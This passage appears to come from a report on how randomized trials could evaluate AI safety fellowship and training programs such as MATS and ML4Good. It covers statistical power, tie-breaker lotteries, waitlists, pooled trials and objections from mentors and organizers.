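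People answered more specific questions less positively. The charity was disappointed by how few said straight after a service that they were likely to change their career path. It reasonably pointed out that such changes might take months or years, but that also makes an immediate survey a poor test of them.

On average, participants in the economists' workshops rated them 6.63 out of 7 for helpfulness. The program probably did help, so the rating was not misleading. But participants filled in the survey as the workshop ended, years before most of the benefit appeared, and they would probably have rated an equally well-run workshop just as highly if it had never led to a publication. The control group could not rate a workshop it did not attend, so the ratings would provide no comparison even if every participant responded.

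Animal Advocacy Careers said it would not use a no-service control group again, because turning away half the applicants had left it with fewer participants while it was still learning how to run its services. By 2023, it was using a different method, according to a review written in a research training program at Charity Entrepreneurship, which had helped found the charity. It looked for former participants with new jobs and asked them in interviews whether they would have gotten those jobs anyway. Two people then scored each case for the charity's contribution and the importance of the job.

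The new method reversed the charity's earlier ranking of its services. After the trials, the charity had guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective than the calls, and a rough model suggested that a scaled-up course would be about twice as cost-effective. Charity Entrepreneurship reports that, on the newer scores, an adjusted placement cost about $3,100 through calls and $6,300 through the course.

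Neither ranking is reliable. The trials compared each service with its own control group, but the two services attracted different applicants, and Reinstein thought the charity had concluded too much from the comparison. The later figures depend on participants' accounts of what they would otherwise have done, and the job-training evidence gives little reason to trust those accounts. The course produced more placements than the calls, 31.9 to 22.1, but the scoring adjusted these to 8.4 for the course and 14.6 for the calls. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the judgments behind the adjustments, which the charity has no control group to check.

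## How many participants a trial needs, and how many AI safety programs have

The two animal advocacy trials had 134 and 321 applicants, and chance could still have produced most of the differences they found. Many AI safety programs admit 30 people or fewer at a time. Before running a trial, an evaluator can calculate how large a program's effect would have to be for the trial to be likely to detect it.

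### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, recommended stating it in the outcome's own units, such as dollars or percentage points, because these are easier to interpret than standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as having a job in AI safety, the formula is

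minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N* × *P* × (1 − *P*)) ]

*N* is the number of people in the draw, *P* is the share of them who win a place, and *p* is the share who would have a safety job without the program. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much outcomes vary from person to person. It is largest when *p* is 0.5, so evaluators who don't know *p* usually assume 0.5 to be cautious (Bloom 2006, *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research*).

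The square root is the standard error of the estimated effect. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a program with no effect would produce such an estimate only 5% of the time. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would give a smaller estimate, which would not be significant. For 80% of trials to give a significant estimate, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero.

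When *p* is 0.5 and half the applicants win, the formula simplifies to 2.8 / √*N*:

| Winners + losers | Minimum detectable effect | Draws of this size needed to detect 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 + 15 (about a LASR Labs cohort) | 51 points | 27 |
| 30 + 30 (about an ARENA cohort) | 36 points | 14 |
| 60 + 60 | 26 points | 7 |
| 120 + 120 (about a MATS cohort) | 18 points | 4 |
| 392 + 392 | 10 points | 1 |

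If half of the fellows would have had safety jobs anyway, the program can raise the share in safety jobs by at most 50 percentage points, so an effect of 51 points is impossible. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many participants.

The invented fellowship had a true effect of 15 points, and its lottery had 50 winners and 50 losers. With *p* at 0.65, the minimum detectable effect is 27 points, and the trial has about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 15. An estimate would have to be at least about 17 points to be statistically significant, so every trial that found a significant benefit would overstate it. This is one reason J-PAL's *Power calculations* warns that published studies tend to give an optimistic idea of how large an effect to expect.

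A low minimum detectable effect can still be hard for a program to achieve. If only 10% of applicants to an introductory course would otherwise enter the field, a trial with 60 winners and 60 losers could detect an effect of about 15 percentage points instead of 26. But the course would have to raise the share from 10% to about 25%, which is a large increase for an introductory course.

Evaluators also have to choose the smallest effect the trial should detect, which could be the smallest one that would justify the program's cost. The invented fellowship costs $40,000 per fellow, so if a funder values each additional placement at $400,000, the fellowship breaks even when it raises the placement rate by 10 percentage points. Detecting an effect of that size takes a trial of 784 people.

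Bloom argued in 1995 that evaluators should use a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, because a funder would change or end a useless program just as it would a harmful one. A one-sided test lowers the multiplier from 2.8 to about 2.5, and the minimum detectable effect for 60 winners and 60 losers from 26 points to 23. The argument is reasonable, but part of the gain comes from accepting weaker evidence, since an estimate 1.65 standard errors above zero counts as a success. A fellowship could also do harm, for example by delaying someone who was about to take a job.

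### Extra controls, unused places and cutoffs

A program with a small cohort and many good applicants can detect slightly smaller effects by following more of the applicants who lose the lottery. With 30 winners and 30 losers, the minimum detectable effect is 36 percentage points, and with 90 losers it is 30. Even an unlimited number of losers would reduce it only to 26, because the average for 30 fellows would still be subject to chance. The extra losers also have to come from the same lottery, because adding applicants from further down the list would reintroduce selection bias.

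For a fixed number of applicants, a program can admit well over half with little loss of precision. The minimum detectable effect is 2% larger with a 60/40 split than with equal groups, and 9% larger with a 70/30 split, according to Bloom's figures. The evaluators of JTPA put two-thirds of applicants in the program group, which made the trial easier for program staff to accept. MATS's summer 2026 list had the same proportions, with 126 offers and 63 people on the waitlist. A lottery with that split among those 189 people could have detected an effect as small as 22 points, compared with 20 points for an even split.

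These figures are for the effect of the offer. The minimum detectable effect for compliers is the minimum detectable effect of the offer divided by the gap in attendance between winners and losers. If the gap is 0.7, as in the earlier school example, a trial needs about twice as many people (1 / 0.7²) to detect an effect of the same size for compliers, so 784 participants become 1,600. J-PAL points out that with a gap of 0.5, a trial needs four times as many.

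Regression discontinuity needs an even larger sample, because admission and the application score are so closely related. Every fellow has a high score and every rejected applicant a lower one, so it is hard to separate the effect of the program from the effect of whatever the score measures. If ρ is the correlation between admission and the score, a cutoff study needs

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many people as a trial. Arthur Goldberger showed in 1972 that this comes to 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve centered on the cutoff, where ρ is about 0.8. Peter Schochet calculated the multiplier for other cases in IES's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report for the U.S. government's education research institute. It rises to 4 if scores are evenly spread and half of the applicants are above the cutoff. It falls to about 1.5 if scores follow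 a bell curve and only 10% get in, but then the comparison is with a trial that also admits only 10%, and such a trial is itself imprecise.

These multipliers apply if the evaluator uses every applicant and a straight line fits all the scores. Schochet considered them probable minimums. Most evaluators discard applicants far from the cutoff, and *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) found that this was the main reason cutoff designs in four education studies needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a trial. Detecting a 10-point effect could therefore take from about 2,200 to more than 13,000 people. In an example from the economist David McKenzie's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, published on Development Impact, a trial needs 264 people, while a cutoff study needs 6,568 if it uses only applicants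 near the cutoff and officials don't always follow the cutoff.

Suppose an evaluator has 60 fellows and 60 near misses, with scores spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff. Since the multiplier is 4, these 120 people provide about as much information as a lottery among 30, and the minimum detectable effect is 51 points. The specialist who audited the 17 programs recognized that most would be too small for this design and suggested simply comparing fellows with near misses instead. That would bring the minimum detectable effect back to 26 points, but the same comparison had 10 points of selection bias in the earlier example with a cutoff at 70.

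### Pooling several programs

Programs that are too small to run a useful trial alone can run one together. Suppose ten programs each hold two draws a year, and each draw has 40 applicants for 20 places. In one year, a joint trial would include 800 people and have a minimum detectable effect of just under 10 points, compared with 31 points for a single program's 80 applicants.

The evaluator compares winners with losers within each draw and then averages the results, as in the school lotteries. *Using Multisite Experiments to Study Cross-Site Variation in Treatment Effects* (Bloom, Raudenbush and colleagues, 2016) does this with a statistical model that gives each site its own baseline. The model avoids several biases that can arise when sites are unbalanced, for example because some can admit a larger share of their applicants than others.

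A pooled trial measures the average effect across programs and gives little information about any one of them. The programs also have to agree on what counts as a safety job and when to check for one. Many people apply to several fellowships, so the 800 entries may represent fewer than 800 people. Someone who loses one program's draw may also win another's, which would shrink the attendance gap between winners and losers.

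The average effect across programs can also be calculated in more than one way. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Multisite or Block-Randomized Trials*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, distinguishes the effect on the average person from the effect of the average site. Suppose one program has 240 people in its draws and an effect of 5 points, and another has 40 people and an effect of 19. The effect on the average person is 7 points, but the effect of the average program is 12. A funder paying for fellowships as a whole would probably want the average per person, while someone deciding whether to start another program might prefer the average per program.

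A hierarchical model can recover some information about single programs. Weiss, Bloom and colleagues (2016), in *How Much Do the Effects of Education and Training Programs Vary*, applied one to 15 trials with between 9 and almost 300 sites each. For AI safety programs, the model would have two levels:

- A person's outcome equals the baseline for their draw, plus their program's effect if they won, plus individual variation.
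- A program's effect equals the average effect across programs, plus that program's own deviation from it. The deviations follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ.

The model then estimates each program's effect as a compromise between its own result and the average of all programs:

estimate for a program = *w* × its own result + (1 − *w*) × the average

*w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the program's own result. With 80 people, SE is about 11 points. If τ is 5 points, *w* is one-sixth. Suppose the average effect is 10 points and one program's own result is 28. The model's estimate for that program is 13, because a result so far above the average is probably mostly luck. If the program still had a result of 28 after five years and 400 people, *w* would be one-half and the estimate would be 19.

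Averaging in this way reduces the typical error across all the programs, and it would have prevented anyone from taking the JTPA centers' wildly different results at face value. But for several years, an exceptional program will look more ordinary than it is. The model also assumes that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect one program to do better than another. That assumption doesn't hold for a nine-day bootcamp and a six-month fellowship, so the model should allow each type of program its own average. With only ten programs, the estimate of τ would also be very uncertain.

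Weiss and colleagues say that effects differ between sites because the sites serve different people, operate in different conditions, and have control groups with different alternatives. All three reasons apply to AI safety programs. This variation adds uncertainty if a funder applies the results to programs outside the trial. With ten programs, the minimum detectable effect rises from 10 points to about 11 if τ is 5 points, and to about 13 if τ is 10 points. These figures are valid only if the ten are a random sample of all programs, and programs that volunteer for a trial may well be unusual.

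### Getting more information from each person

Evaluators can also reduce the standard error by using data collected about applicants before random assignment. If these data explain a share *R*² of the variation in outcomes, the minimum detectable effect is multiplied by √(1 − *R*²). Bloom calculates that an *R*² of 0.25 reduces it as much as adding a third more participants would, and an *R*² of 0.5 reduces it as much as doubling the number of participants.

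MATS found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings. If application data predicted safety jobs equally well, detecting a 10-point effect would take 588 people instead of 784, which would make the application files worth keeping. That estimate may be optimistic, though, because most applicants have no earlier safety job to help predict a later one. The evaluator should choose the background measures before seeing any results.

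Drawing lots separately within groups of similar applicants has much the same benefit. It can also prevent an uneven draw like the one for the 2006 economists' workshop.

The choice of outcome also affects how many participants a trial needs. A yes-or-no measure at 18 months doesn't distinguish between someone hired in the second month and someone hired in the seventeenth. Suppose that people take an average of 18 months to find their first safety job without a fellowship, with a standard deviation of 6 months, and that the fellowship shortens everyone's time by 3 months. If the times follow a bell curve, the share who have found a job by 18 months rises from 50% to 69%. A trial needs about 215 people to detect that difference, but about 125 to detect the 3-month difference in average times. Time to first role also fits MATS's stated aim of getting people into safety careers quickly.

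The evaluator still has to include people who have not found a safety job by the time the study ends. Using methods from medical research, where many patients are still alive at the end of a trial, the evaluator can record these people's time to a safety job as "more than 24 months". But if most people in both groups are still looking, measuring time to a job has little advantage over recording whether each person found one.

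### When a few people produce most of the impact

Funders ultimately care about what fellows achieve, and many think research achievement is very unequal. One person who has rated hundreds of applicants to AI safety programs expects that the best three participants in a bootcamp of 15 will often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If so, average research impact is almost impossible to measure with samples of this size.

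Suppose 1 person in 100 produces 100 units of useful research and everyone else produces 1. The average is about 2 units, half of it from the top 1%, and the standard deviation is almost 10. A trial would need about 19,000 people to detect a program that raised the average by 20%.

In a trial with 60 winners and 60 losers, there is about a 30% chance that neither group has anyone of this kind. If one group has one such person and the other has none, the first group's average will be more than two and a half times the second's. If that person is among the winners, an evaluator could easily conclude that the program transformed its fellows' research, even though the person would have done brilliant work anyway. Real distributions can be even more unequal than this one, and some have no finite standard deviation, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

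An evaluator can get a more precise estimate by counting the people who reach a milestone, such as publishing a safety paper, instead of measuring their impact. This measures the effect on typical fellows, who may not produce most of the program's value. Counting only outstanding results, such as founding a research organization, is closer to what funders want to know but requires a large sample. A trial would need about 2,300 people to detect that a program had doubled the share who founded an organization from 2% to 4%.

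Trials can therefore show whether programs move people into the field, but not whether they raise the field's total output. To judge the effect on output, funders will have to study the few most important cases in detail, including what those people would have done otherwise. The job-training surveys showed why such judgments are weak evidence, but no feasible trial would be large enough to replace them.

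### What a null result means

Suppose a program runs a lottery with 60 winners and 60 losers. Eighteen months later, 36 winners (60%) and 33 losers (55%) have safety jobs. The estimated effect is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9. This is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the program doesn't work.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −13 to +23 points, so the data are reasonably compatible both with a harmful program and with one that would be an excellent use of money. J-PAL warns that people may use a result like this to justify ending a program, and advises researchers not to go ahead with a study that is too small to be informative. That is good advice for a standalone study. But a program that holds a lottery in every round can combine the results from all its rounds, so a small first lottery can still be useful if everyone agrees beforehand not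 to judge the program by its result.

To argue that a program has no worthwhile effect, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. She chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as the 10 points at which the invented fellowship breaks even, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. (The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.) Here the interval runs from −10 to +20, so the evaluator can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. If a program had no effect, a trial would need about 860 people to have an 80% chance of passing this test, slightly more than it would need to detect a 10-point effect.

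A funder may have to decide before anyone has data on 860 people. Bayesian analysis is useful here because it shows how much a new result should change what the funder already had reason to believe. Earlier sections reported several effects on careers: about 10 points for advising calls (starting a new role), 6 to 8 for NIH postdoctoral fellowships (winning a later award), and 3 and 16 for early-career research grants (winning another grant). These average about 9 points, but the outcomes are only loosely comparable, only the calls were tested in a randomized trial, and published estimates tend to be too high. A reasonable starting belief might therefore be an effect of 6 points with a standard deviation of 6.

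The updated estimate is an average of the starting belief and the trial's result, each weighted by one over its squared standard error (or standard deviation, for the belief):

(6/6² + 5/9²) ÷ (1/6² + 1/9²) = 5.7 points

The updated belief has a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that the program has any benefit rises from 84% to 87%, so the "null" result makes the funder slightly more confident that the program helps. The chance that the effect is at least 10 points falls from 25% to 19%.

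People who start with different beliefs will end with different ones. The next table shows each person's probability that the effect is at least 10 points, assuming that everyone's beliefs before the trial have the same standard deviation of 6. The last column shows this probability if the pooled trial of 800 people also gives an estimate of 5 points, with a standard error of 3.5.

| Effect expected beforehand | Before any trial | After 120 people | After 800 people |
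| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points (a skeptic) | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 6 points (based on comparable studies) | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| 15 points (an enthusiast) | 80% | 65% | 21% |

The small trial hardly changes anyone's mind. An estimate of 5 points from the large trial would not be statistically significant either, but it would give even the enthusiast good reason to doubt that the program breaks even. Because conclusions from a small trial depend so much on the starting belief, a funder should write that belief down before seeing the results and check whether another reasonable starting belief would change the decision.

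## Trial designs an AI safety program could use, and the objections to them

One cohort of an AI safety program is too small to give a clear answer, so an evaluator needs a design that the program can repeat in every round without wrecking its admissions. Four designs might do, though they measure different things and have different costs:

| Design | What it would estimate | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
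| Tie-breaker lottery | Effect of the whole program on applicants near the admission line | Some fellows are not the ones mentors would have picked |
| Randomized waitlist | Effect of starting now instead of some months later | The program has to promise places in its next cohort |
| Random assignment of components, or between programs | Effect of one part of a program, or the difference between two programs | Staff time and coordination |
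| Retrospective comparison at the cutoff | Effect on applicants near the cutoff, plus any bias that the scores don't remove | A few weeks of looking up careers |

### Tie-breaker lotteries

In a tie-breaker design, a program admits its highest-scoring applicants outright, rejects the lowest and draws lots among those in between. YouWiN! awarded its grants this way, and a Nebraska program did the same with scholarships.

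Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, worked out what a program learns and what it gives up as the draw gets wider. In their basic model, half of the applicants get in, scores are evenly spread, and outcomes follow one straight line for people in the program and another for people outside it. If Δ is the share of applicants in the draw, the study gives

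1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as much information as a strict cutoff. (Twice the information means that half as many people give the same precision.) A full lottery gives four times as much as a cutoff, which matches the multiplier in the previous section.

If the program helps high scorers more than low scorers, admitting strictly by score produces the largest total benefit. A draw then loses a share Δ² of the advantage that strict selection has over a full lottery. The loss grows with the square of Δ because a wider draw reassigns more places, and does so between people whose scores are further apart.

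| Share of applicants in the draw | Information, compared with a full lottery | Share of the advantage of selection given up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (strict cutoff) | 25% | 0% |
| 33% | 41% | 11% |
| 50% | 58% | 25% |
| 67% | 77% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

High scorers may well have better careers with or without the program, but the program's benefit is only the improvement it causes. If a fellowship helps everyone equally, choosing fellows by lottery produces the same total benefit as choosing them by score, even though the fellows will look less impressive. If it helps weaker applicants more, a lottery produces more total benefit.

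Owen and Varian also derived the best size for the draw. Let *b* be how steeply the program's benefit rises with the score, and λ the value of a precise estimate for later decisions. For *b* between zero and λ, the best share to randomize is

Δ = √(1 − *b*/λ)

A strict cutoff is best once *b* is as large as λ. Few people could put a number on λ, so the paper suggests choosing the smallest lottery that gives a fixed share of the information from a full lottery. In its model, randomizing 43% of applicants gives half the information and loses 18% of the advantage of selection.

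Most fellowships admit far fewer than half of their applicants. Owen and Varian considered a program with places for 15% of applicants, which could admit the top 10% outright and half of the next 10% by lottery. This design was about 1.6 times as efficient as a cutoff at the 85th percentile for estimating how the program's effect changes with an applicant's score.

### How research funders choose who enters the draw

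Research funders already hold partial lotteries, though usually for reasons other than evaluation. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) tried them for postdoctoral fellowships between 2018 and 2020 and has allowed them in all its schemes since 2021. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, staff put numbered slips in opaque capsules, draw the capsules from a clear bowl and film the process. The first draw in its main project scheme affected only 9 of 278 proposals.

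*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule for deciding which proposals enter a funding lottery. Its model treats each score as a mixture of the proposal's quality, the reviewer's strictness and noise. Each proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better. For example, a proposal with two rivals, one with a 40% chance of being better and the other with a 10% chance, has an expected rank of 1.5. The foundation would draw lots among proposals whose 50% uncertainty range for expected rank overlaps the funding line.

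Heyard and colleagues applied the rule to the foundation's February 2020 call for postdoctoral fellowships, in which five panels discussed 79 proposals. Two panels needed no draw, and the other three would have drawn lots among ten people for five fellowships. Drawing lots is a sensible way to break ties, but a trial with ten people could detect only an effect of about 89 percentage points or more. To measure its effect, a program has to include in the draw people whom its selectors can, to some extent, tell apart.

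The British Academy uses a much wider draw for its small research grants. Reviewers check only whether an application meets a quality threshold, and winners are drawn at random from the roughly 60% that do. With more than 1,100 applications in the latest round, about 660 would have entered the draw. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports who applied and who won, but not yet whether the grants improved anyone's research. Grants last up to two years, so the academy extended the trial from 2025 to 2028 to allow time for results.

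### Randomized waitlists

A program can also run a waitlist trial, in which it promises a place to everyone who qualifies and randomly chooses who goes first. The later group serves as the control group until it starts. MATS's summer 2026 cohort began in June and its autumn cohort began on September 28, so a waitlist trial using those cohorts would have had less than four months to compare fellows with controls.

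After that, the trial could measure only the effect of starting a few months earlier, which would still be somewhat useful for a program that aims to speed people up. The later group would get its first safety jobs nearly four months after the earlier group on average if nobody could enter the field without the fellowship, and at the same time if the fellowship made no difference. Assuming, as in the previous section, that the time people take to find a job has a standard deviation of six months, detecting a four-month gap would take about 70 people, and detecting a one-month gap would take about 1,100.

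Promising waitlisted applicants a place in the next cohort leaves fewer places for new applicants. If MATS had promised autumn places to all 63 people on its summer waitlist, they would have filled just over half of a 120-person cohort.

Waitlists suit short courses better. ML4Good interviews about 40 people for a camp of 20. If it judged all 40 good enough, it could randomly assign 20 to the next camp and 20 to the one after, and test both groups between the two camps. A trial of that size could detect a gain in test scores as small as about 0.9 standard deviations, or 0.6 if a test before the camp explained half of the variation in scores. A nine-day course might well raise scores on its own material by that much, but the trial would not show whether knowing the material leads to a career.

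### Randomizing parts of a program, or between programs

A program can also randomly assign fellows after admission, so that nobody loses a place. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, most fellows meet a research manager every week, and the program offers workshops on different parts of the research process. MATS could randomly choose half of its fellows to receive extra meetings or extra workshops.

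A program could test two components at once with a factorial design. Of 120 fellows, 30 would get extra research management and extra workshops, 30 only the extra management, 30 only the extra workshops and 30 neither. To estimate the effect of the extra management, the evaluator would compare the 60 fellows who got it with the 60 who did not, and then do the same for the workshops. Each comparison uses all 120 fellows and could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation in an outcome such as outside experts' ratings of the fellows' final reports. With three cohorts of that size, the evaluator could detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

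A component trial cannot show whether the whole fellowship works. One part also probably has a smaller effect than the whole, so any effect on careers would be very hard to detect. The design is most useful for expensive parts that the program might drop. MATS's extension, for example, lasts 6 to 12 months, longer than the fellowship, and roughly 80% of recent applicants got in. If 100 fellows applied for 80 extensions, MATS could accept the best 60 and draw lots for the other 20 places among the remaining 40.

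Two programs could also agree to randomly assign between them the applicants whom both want and who would accept either, as was done with the top-ranked students in the STEM summer programs. This would measure how much the programs' effects differ, and the difference may be small. If one program raised the share of people in safety jobs by 15 points and the other by 10, detecting the difference would take about 3,100 people.

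### Comparing past applicants at the cutoff

The evaluation specialist who audited 17 programs proposed a design that needs no lottery. A program uses its stored application scores to compare the current jobs of people who scored just above and just below the cutoff. It should publish its analysis plan before anyone links scores to careers, since otherwise it could run the comparison privately and release only a flattering result. It also needs applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their applications for research.

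This is the cheapest of the four designs, but MATS's data don't suit it well. In summer 2026, common scores mainly decided who reached the last stage, where each mentor or research stream ranked its own applicants. Streams ranked only about 13% of the lowest-scoring fifth of final-stage applicants on the main research track. Crossing the cutoff therefore raised an applicant's chance of attending by at most 13 percentage points. A study of the effect on compliers, the applicants who attend only if they cross the cutoff, would need about 60 times as many people as one in which everyone above the cutoff attended.

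### A tie-breaker lottery in the MATS funnel

The summer 2026 admissions figures in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* show how a tie-breaker trial might work in practice. That analysis is one of 31 put online in May 2026 without a named author. They need some care because their headlines sometimes contradict their tables. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* claims that applicants in the bottom several tenths by score "essentially never get ranked", but its table shows that 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest were ranked. The 25% ceiling mentioned in the first section comes from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, where two of the three figures exceed it.

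The counts are more reliable. The 126 offers and 63 waitlisted applicants add up to the 189 whom at least one stream ranked, and MATS's public page for the program also gives 120 fellows. The analyses give about 600 people at the last stage and the table gives 804, but the lower figure seems to refer to the main research track, where 638 people reached that stage.

**Who enters the draw.** Each stream first picks the applicants it is unwilling to lose, and they get places outright. If the streams pick 66 of the 189 applicants, 60 places remain for the other 123, so the draw produces 60 winners and 63 losers. This trial could detect an effect as small as 25 percentage points, compared with 22 if all 189 had entered a draw for 126 places. Guaranteeing places to the streams' favorites reduces precision only slightly because the remaining applicants split almost evenly into winners and losers.

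On average, about 31 of the 60 winners would be people MATS actually put on the waitlist. They would make up a quarter of the cohort, and the rest would be people MATS did offer a place.

The draw takes place within each stream, so no mentor gets a fellow they did not rank. A stream with two places and three ranked applicants could admit its first choice and draw between the other two for the second place. An applicant whom several streams want has to choose one before the draw, or they would have several chances to win. A stream that ranks only as many people as it has places contributes nothing to the trial, so fewer than 123 people would take part unless mentors ranked more. Mentors could do so, because streams invited another 330 applicants to a work test or interview but did not rank them.

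**Consent.** J-PAL's *Randomization's capacity for flexibility* describes a trial designed for Pursuit, which trains low-income adults in New York for technology jobs and also selects in several stages. Applicants would consent at the start, and those who passed the final interview would enter a random draw. The trial had not begun when J-PAL described it. COOP Careers' *Randomized control trial FAQs*, written for applicants to another career fellowship, describes a similar order: people register and agree to take part, staff check whether they qualify, and a computer then randomly assigns them.

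MATS should make the lottery an admission rule for all applicants and ask for consent only to follow their careers. If applicants could avoid the lottery by refusing to be studied, the confident ones might refuse. Applicants would decide whether to consent before they knew the lottery result, so refusals could not make the winners differ systematically from the losers.

**Pre-registration.** Before the draw, the evaluator publishes a dated plan stating which outcomes will be measured and how they will be analyzed. The main outcome could be full-time paid work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with time to first role and publications as secondary outcomes. The plan needs a rule for what counts as safety work, particularly at companies that also build AI systems.

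The trial also needs a rule for how to count fellows who are on MATS's own extension. MATS scheduled its summer 2026 decisions for mid-March to early April, so the 18-month follow-up would fall between mid-September and early October 2027. A fellow who began a 12-month extension in September 2026 would be finishing it around then. If the evaluator counted extensions as safety jobs, the trial would partly measure MATS's spending. It would be better to record extensions separately and check everyone again a year later.

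**Coding the outcomes.** At 18 months, two coders look up every winner and loser on staff pages, LinkedIn and publication databases. They shouldn't know who won, but a LinkedIn profile that lists MATS would reveal it. An assistant could first extract only what each person was doing in the target month, remove any mention of MATS and give the result to the coders. If each coder spends half an hour per person, 123 people would take 123 hours, or about $6,000 at $50 an hour.

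**Analysis.** The evaluator compares winners with losers within each stream, whether or not they attended. Losers who get into a later cohort still count as losers. MATS agrees beforehand to publish the result and to pool it with the results of later rounds, because one round would probably be inconclusive. After four rounds of this size, the trial could detect an effect of about 13 points.

MATS would also have to decide what to tell applicants who lose the draw. The SNSF tells applicants in its letters that a draw decided the outcome, so those who lose learn that their proposal was very good. MATS could go further and give them a certificate saying that they had qualified. This would be kind, but if employers valued the certificate as much as admission, the trial would no longer measure the effect of the fellowship's name, only that of its money, mentoring and contacts.

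### Mentors choose their fellows

MATS's main objection to a lottery is that mentors select the fellows and volunteer their time. MATS regards mentors as its most important clients, can't make them take people they don't want, and worries that even slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time.

Holding the lottery within each stream's own list answers most of this. A mentor who sees a clear difference between her second and third choices can guarantee the second a place, and a mentor who dislikes the idea can opt out. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part, so MATS could probably replace a few who left over a lottery. It could exempt the most sought-after mentors, who would be hard to replace. The results would then apply only to the streams that took part, and mentors who are willing to accept a lottery may differ from the others.

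### Results may come too late

Many people in AI safety expect AI systems to match human abilities within a few years. MATS says its most important results, such as new research organizations, appear 6 to 18 months after a program ends, and that every cohort matters in the meantime. If a summer 2027 cohort followed the 2026 calendar, its 18-month results would arrive in autumn 2028.

This objection is stronger the less money funders will spend after the results come in. If they expect to support fellowships until 2032, an answer in 2028 can guide four years of grants. If they expect nothing after 2028 to matter, they have no reason to run the trial. Between these extremes, the evaluator can report earlier outcomes, such as jobs at six months, and can begin the comparison of past applicants immediately.

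Short timelines also make it worse to run an ineffective program, because a fellowship takes three months of a fellow's time and some of a senior researcher's. MATS argues that the best applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option. That is probably true of people who already have a job offer, but it is less clear for people who would have found a job during those three months if they had kept looking.

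### Randomizing is unfair to strong applicants

A fellowship can come at a turning point in someone's career, and being turned down by chance may seem worse than being turned down in favor of a better applicant. Pursuit acknowledges that it has to weigh the benefit of strong evidence against the downside of withholding opportunities from qualified people.

However, the lottery doesn't reduce the number of places. In the MATS example, 63 ranked applicants miss out with or without it. The alternative is to select applicants by judgment, which may not be very reliable. Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels reviewed the same grant proposals. The panels' agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The SNSF argues that a draw between equally good proposals is the fairest method because applicants' backgrounds can't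 affect the result.

Researchers seem fairly willing to accept randomized selection. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) cites surveys in which most PhD-level scientists supported some randomization in grant funding. The SNSF says applicants generally accepted the decisions in its pilot. The British Academy's chief executive reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). These are mostly the funders' own accounts, and a £10,000 grant may matter less to a career than a fellowship would.

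The fairness argument is also weaker for a wide draw. The SNSF draws lots only among proposals that its reviewers can't separate, whereas the MATS trial would include people whom mentors had ranked. A program that widens the draw to get a larger sample should say so and tell applicants the rules before they apply. Its justification would be that it needs to know whether the fellowship works and that everyone in the draw was good enough to get in.

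### Some programs have a standard instead of a shortage

A lottery makes sense if a program turns away people it would like to admit. Some programs instead set a fixed standard and leave places empty if too few applicants meet it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches workshops on reasoning, ran a small randomized trial in 2012 but did not repeat it. CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* explains that randomized admissions would have been expensive, because staff would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then turn them away.

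J-PAL says a program can get enough people for a trial by relaxing its admission criteria or recruiting more applicants. Pursuit chose to recruit more because it wanted to measure the effect on the people it normally serves. It planned to admit two-thirds of qualified applicants, so it would have needed only about 50% more qualified applicants than places.

A third design fills empty places by lottery. The bootcamp in the first section had room for 25 people but only 15 applicants who met its standard. It could admit all 15 and draw lots for the other ten places among the 20 applicants who came closest. Nobody who would have gotten in would lose a place. The trial would estimate the effect on people just below the standard, which would show the program whether the standard is too strict. Ten camps would provide 200 people, enough to detect an effect of about 20 points. However, weaker participants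 might slow down the rest of the class.

### The best few applicants never enter the draw

An organizer who has worked with ML4Good says a camp exists mostly for its three best participants, because impact is so unequal. A tie-breaker lottery admits those people outright, so it can't measure the program's effect on them.

The specialist who audited the programs replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without any program, so the effect may be largest near the cutoff. That is possible, but the trial cannot test it, and a mentor might instead help an exceptional researcher far more than an average one.

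It is also uncertain how well selectors can identify the best people in advance. One senior researcher who reviewed his early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers found he had rated the two strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ML4Good organizer, by contrast, can't remember anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. If the senior researcher's experience is typical, the draw will include some future top researchers, but too few to measure the program's effect on them.

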